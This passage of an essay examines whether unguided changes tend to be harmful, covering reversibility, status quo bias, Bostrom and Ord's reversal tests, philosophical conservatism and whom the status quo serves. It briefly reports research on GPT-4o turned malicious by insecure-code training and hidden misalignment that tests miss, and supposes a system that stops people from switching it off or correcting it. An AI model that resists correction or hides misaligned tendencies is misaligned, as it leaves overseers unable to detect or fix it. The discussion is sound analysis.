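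Switching a system off often removes its benefits along with its harms. If Twitter had stopped ranking tweets by engagement, users would have felt less anger, but they would also have lost the small increase in happiness that the ranking gave them. A system that affects hundreds of variables may do a lot of good and a lot of harm in ways that people can't separate.

AI models can be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its malicious answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers malicious. In broader tests, though, some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't fully returned to their original levels even after longer training. Wang and colleagues warn that their results don't show that light retraining can fix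 every kind of misbehaviour.

They also had the advantage of knowing what was wrong and which questions would reveal it. In another experiment, they mixed different amounts of bad material into the training set. When only 5 percent of the set was bad, the pattern associated with questionable characters was already more active, although the model still gave no malicious answers in the usual tests. People can't decide to undo a change their tests don't detect. Restoring an earlier copy of a model also doesn't undo what the faulty version did while people were using it.

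Some changes, such as a death or the extinction of a species, are impossible to reverse. Others people could reverse but don't. Neth points out that an institution may have legal or organisational reasons to keep pursuing a proxy after it starts doing harm. People may also have rearranged their lives around the new setting, so that going back would be disruptive too. And if a system can prevent people from switching it off or correcting it, they may be unable to undo any of its effects, even those that would otherwise have been easy to reverse.

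## Status quo bias and the question of good for whom

People who want to reverse a change assume that the old setting was better, but they may judge this poorly because people tend to favour whatever they already have. The world may seem "already pretty good", as Amodei and colleagues put it, mainly because it is familiar. If so, that impression is weak evidence that random changes tend to be harmful.

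In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) define *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They begin with experiments that suggest the bias is common. In one, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate and then offered them a swap. About half of the students should have received the gift they liked less, but about 90 percent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord admit that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which wouldn't be irrational.

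Fondness is a less likely explanation for the results of a survey of electricity customers in California. One group had much more reliable power than the other, and both were offered the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable power, 60.2 percent chose the service they already had and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of the customers with unreliable power, 58.3 percent chose to keep it and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service. Some of them may have needed a better supply less because they had bought generators. But Bostrom and Ord point out that further experiments have ruled out many such explanations, including the cost of switching.

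Status quo bias weakens the argument that people's choices show which settings are good. Staff who leave the thermostat at 21 °C might also have left it at 19 °C if they had found it there. Leaving it alone is therefore weaker evidence of what they like than changing it would be.

The bias might also be useful. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) argues that inclinations like this one probably have some lasting adaptive value. That is plausible for unfamiliar food, since an animal that keeps to what it has already eaten safely is likely to live longer. It's less clear how the same instinct would help someone choose an electricity tariff.

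### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's test for status quo bias works as follows:

1. Somebody thinks that a proposed change to a variable, such as an increase in human intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. They consider a change to the same variable in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that would be bad too, they are committed to the view that the variable is at a *local optimum*, a setting better than those just above and just below it.
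4. They then have to explain why the variable would be there, since only a few of its possible settings can be local optima.
5. If they have no good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test doesn't prove that anyone is biased, and a good explanation is enough to pass it. It is also weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord mention in a footnote, because a wide range of settings is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. With the squared-distance value function from the office example, steps of equal size in both directions do harm only when the best setting is within half a step of the present one. If the present setting is in the middle of a 100-unit scale, and the best is equally likely to be anywhere on it, the chance that both steps do harm is 1 percent for a step of 1 unit and 40 percent for a step of 40. The harm premise is mostly about large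 changes, so it requires a less unlikely coincidence than the view that Bostrom and Ord criticise.

The preference for the present level of atmospheric oxygen, about 21 percent, passes the test. Too little oxygen is dangerous because human lungs evolved for the present level. With too much, materials catch fire more easily and burn faster, and US workplace safety rules treat air with more than 23.5 percent oxygen as hazardous. People have also designed buildings and fire precautions around the present level, so there are good reasons to oppose a large change in either direction. The preference is therefore more than a liking for the familiar, though this doesn't show that 21 percent is exactly the best level.

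Human lifespan is a more doubtful case. The US President's Council on Bioethics suggested in *Beyond Therapy* that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them. The Council noticed that this could also be a reason to shorten lives, since US life expectancy had risen by thirty years in a century. It said that it wouldn't favour a return to shorter lives, but also that the present average wasn't ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the Council thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it needs to argue why the present length is best.

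Such an argument is conceivable. Longer lives might let the same people hold power for longer, and this harm could outweigh the benefit of extra years once people lived past, say, 90. But somebody would have to show that the harm starts to outweigh the benefit near the present lifespan and not at 60 or 200. Evolution is little help in showing this, because natural selection favours leaving descendants, which isn't the same as living long.

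A variable that fails the reversal test can still support the harm premise. If longer lives would be better, a treatment designed to lengthen them could do a lot of good. But a machine that alters the water supply or the price of food for an unrelated purpose might lengthen lives or shorten them. Bostrom and Ord argue only that a small change in the *appropriate* direction would usually be an improvement, and an unguided change isn't aimed in that direction.

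### The double reversal test

Some people will reply that the present setting isn't the best, but that changing it would be too disruptive. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test for this reply, and they introduce it with a story.

A chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage, so people take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the contamination. Should they poison the water again to prevent this?

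Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to poison the water to keep intelligence from rising. If it's good to let intelligence rise at that point, they argue, it would also have been good to raise it without any accident. Both cases would require new school curricula and other adjustments, so anyone who refuses to poison the water has already decided that the higher intelligence is worth the disruption.

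The same reasoning favours longer lives. If pollution threatened to shorten healthy lives, most people would welcome a drug that slowed ageing enough to compensate. If the pollution then cleared up, hardly anyone would take up heavy smoking to get back to the old lifespan.

By contrast, the preference for the present level of oxygen in the air survives both tests. Suppose that a natural process lowered the level by 4 percentage points and engineers restored it. If the natural process later reversed, the level would rise to 25 percent, and people would have good reason to remove the excess.

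One might object that people refuse to poison the water because they think it is wrong to harm others deliberately, not because they have weighed the consequences. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two cases may differ morally in this way. They claim only that the expected consequences are nearly the same.

### Which replies support the harm premise

Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to pass the reversal test. Three are relevant to random changes, but not all three support the harm premise.

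The evolved-fit reply to the charge of status quo bias directly supports the claim that random changes tend to be harmful. If evolution has brought a variable close to its best setting, large changes in either direction do harm, whether deliberate or not. Bostrom and Ord think this probably holds for the ratio of heart size to body size. They don't think it holds for intelligence, for much the same reasons that Bostrom and Sandberg's evolutionary optimality challenge allows for.

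Transition costs are another reason random changes tend to be harmful, even when the present setting isn't especially good. In Bostrom and Ord's example, few people doubt that the metric system is superior, but adopting it might cost the United States more than it is worth. Suppose that adjusting to a change lowers the total by 5 points once, and that the change is then equally likely to make every year 2 points better or 2 points worse. The average outcome is a loss of 5 points, however long people wait. Someone who can pick the better result makes up the loss in two and a half years. Deliberate reformers can therefore often justify a transition cost that a random change would not.

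The reply from risk is different because it assumes what the harm premise is supposed to show. Under this reply, people should leave a variable alone if the potential losses are much larger than the potential gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty alone is no reason to expect larger losses, since a change could also turn out much better than anyone foresaw. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could easily have imagined new dangers but not literature, music or medicine. Anyone using the reply from risk therefore needs some other reason to think that losses will outweigh gains, such as evolved fit or a value function that bends downwards.

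### Defences based on uncertainty

Several philosophers have argued that it is reasonable to favour what already exists. Bushnell (2022), in *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, credits much of the recent interest in this question to the British philosopher Michael Oakeshott.

In his 1956 essay *On Being Conservative*, Oakeshott argued that innovation brings a certain loss and only a possible gain, so the innovator should have to show that a change is likely to be beneficial. A change can still be worthwhile if the certain loss is small and the possible gain is large. For example, a reform that is sure to lose 2 points and might gain 10 is worthwhile if the chance of the gain is above 20 percent. A reformer can try to show that the chance is that high, but nobody has tried to show this for a change that is a by-product of something else, and there may be no reason to believe it. Oakeshott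 also preferred changes that respond to a specific defect, which unguided changes do only by luck.

*Analytic Conservatism* (Brennan and Hamlin, 2004) uses the tools of economics to argue for a bias towards the status quo. According to *Analytic radicalism* (Taylor, 2013), the argument relies on concave value functions. When a value function is concave, balanced random changes do harm on average, so people who don't mind risk for its own sake should still behave somewhat as if they did.

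Taylor shows that the argument can be reversed if people can leave. Suppose a reform is equally likely to improve life in a province by 10 points or worsen it by 20, for an average loss of 5. If residents can move to a neighbouring province when the reform goes badly, and end up only 4 points worse off than before, the average becomes a gain of 3. Provinces whose residents can leave easily therefore have a reason to experiment. But this requires somewhere else to go, and a machine that changed the atmosphere, or the economy of every province at once, would remove that option.

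The shape of the curve also affects how much there is to lose. *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind* (O'Hara 2014) reports that Brennan and Hamlin contrast conservatives with people committed to a single ideal. For these idealists, value drops steeply on either side of the ideal, so nearly every other society is about equally bad. The drop is gentler for conservatives, so the present may be worth almost as much to them as the ideal. An idealist and a conservative could therefore agree on every fact about their society and still disagree about the harm premise, because the idealist sees little in the present that a random change could destroy.

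In their later article *Practical conservatism*, Brennan and Hamlin defend the status quo by pointing to facts about how societies work, especially the role of conventions such as which side of the road to drive on.

O'Hara's own version of conservatism starts from the complexity of society, which makes both data and theories about it unreliable. He admits that this isn't enough, because a politician who can't predict a policy's effects might go ahead in the hope that they will be good. He adds that people typically undervalue the present state of society, and concludes that changes should be small, reversible where possible, and each carefully evaluated before the next. He defends these principles only for a reasonably well-off and peaceful democracy. Ignorance about the effects of change is a much weaker reason for caution in a country at war or in a famine.

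### Giving existing things extra worth

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended the stronger view that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that exists even if they could replace it with something more valuable. People can value a cathedral as a particular building, not merely for the amount of beauty it contains. They can also value a grandparent's watch because of their personal connection to it. Cohen added that people should accept some things as given rather than treat everything as material to reshape.

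Jacob Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that if Cohen is right, status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. He gives the example of Job in the Bible, who loses his ten children and later has ten more. Nobody would say that the new children make up for the old ones, even if they are just as good. Similarly, a person in love wouldn't replace their partner with someone who had all the same qualities and was slightly funnier.

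Nebel says that someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence could answer Bostrom and Ord by saying that either change would damage an existing way of life worth preserving. He calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still be more important.

Nebel also describes a case that helps to separate Cohen's view from the others. A genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without any transition costs. The road signs change by magic, and drivers wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left. Now suppose that the genie can also guarantee that a replacement is better than the original. The arguments from uncertainty, concavity and convention no longer apply, but Cohen would still have a reason to keep the cathedral. (Oakeshott would have some reason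 too, because he counted the loss of familiar things as a real loss.)

Cohen's view can make random changes harmful on average even when nothing else does. Suppose a painting is worth 10 points and its replacement is equally likely to be worth 7 or 13. The average change is zero, but if the existing painting deserves 2 extra points because it is already there, the average change becomes a loss of 2.

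However, Cohen's principle concerns valuable things, while the harm premise concerns the settings of variables. The principle applies well to languages, forests and friendships, but much less to air temperature or inflation, since few people cherish 2 percent inflation as the particular rate it is. It is also a moral view that many people reject, so an argument about AI risk that relied on it would persuade only those who share it. The arguments from evolved fit, transition costs and concavity don't have this limitation.

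Cohen's principle also does not protect everything that exists. Nebel notes that in cases of injustice, the status quo preserves bad things, and O'Hara asks whether a conservative should love or despise something horrible that already exists. We can't answer that without knowing whom the present arrangement serves.

### For whom the present is good

A setting can be good for the people who control it and bad for others, and asking those others may not reveal the problem. Nebel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people in hopeless positions often adjust their wishes to what they can get, so that a dominated housewife may even come to prefer her situation. Nebel thinks such a preference is irrational and is little evidence of what is good for her. If he is right, contentment with the status quo is poor evidence that it is good, particularly among people with little power to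 change it.

A large part of humanity has an income that is far from good. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that about 800 million people, roughly one in ten, were living on less than 3 dollars a day. If the value of income is its natural logarithm, as in the earlier example of a random pay change, random changes hurt these people most, even though they have so much room for improvement.

| Daily income | Random gain or loss of 1 dollar is as bad as a certain loss of | Value of a certain gain of 1 dollar |
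|---|---|---|
| 3 dollars | 17 cents | 0.288 |
| 60 dollars | less than 1 cent | 0.017 |

A guided change that adds a dollar a day is worth about 17 times as much to the poorer person as to the richer one. An unguided change that is equally likely to add or remove a dollar makes both worse off on average, but it harms the poorer person far more. People in extreme poverty therefore have the most to gain from deliberate help and are the least able to absorb a random shock. A by-product that steadily raised incomes would still help them, as economic growth has helped many people, but only because it changes incomes in a favourable direction.

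Child mortality is also much higher than anyone would want. The United Nations estimates that about 4.8 million children died before the age of five in 2023, or 37 of every 1,000 born. The rate was nearly 70 per 1,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and 2 or 3 in the safest countries.

We can expect random changes to child mortality to be harmful because the present rate depends on continuous effort. The argument from concavity doesn't apply, since each death counts as much as any other. Two centuries ago, about 400 of every 1,000 children died before their fifth birthday. Vaccines, clean water, better food and trained midwives have brought the worldwide rate down to 37, and a change that disrupted them could push it back up. A change could save at most those 37 children per 1,000, while a return to the old rate would kill about 360 more. The magnitude version of the harm premise is therefore true,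 even though the present rate is plainly not good enough. A well-run vaccination campaign lowers the rate because, unlike a random change, it is designed to.

Bostrom and Ord consider a treatment that raises intelligence but that only the wealthy can afford. They suggest that anyone who objects to it because it would increase inequality should say whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. They note an exception for a person whose welfare is exactly average. Changing that person's welfare in either direction makes society less equal, so equality is at a local optimum with respect to them. So if everybody starts out equal, random gains and losses will make them less equal even if the average stays the same.

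The interests of people and animals can conflict. Farmers slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them from crowded indoor farms. Keeping more birds in each shed makes the meat cheaper for buyers but gives each bird less room. A shed could therefore be at a local optimum for buyers but very far from one for the birds.

Suppose an unguided change disrupts chicken farming. People lose 3 points of welfare through higher prices and lost jobs, while chickens that are no longer crowded together gain 5. The change is a loss overall only if a point for a chicken counts for less than three-fifths of a point for a person. The harm premise can't settle how much animals matter, and people who disagree about that may reasonably disagree about whether the present is good.

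Even someone who gives animals' interests a great deal of weight has little reason to hope for unguided changes. A system that aims only to lower the price of chicken would have an incentive to fit more birds into each shed, and the birds would be worse off. A law that sets a minimum amount of space for each bird is much more likely to improve their lives.
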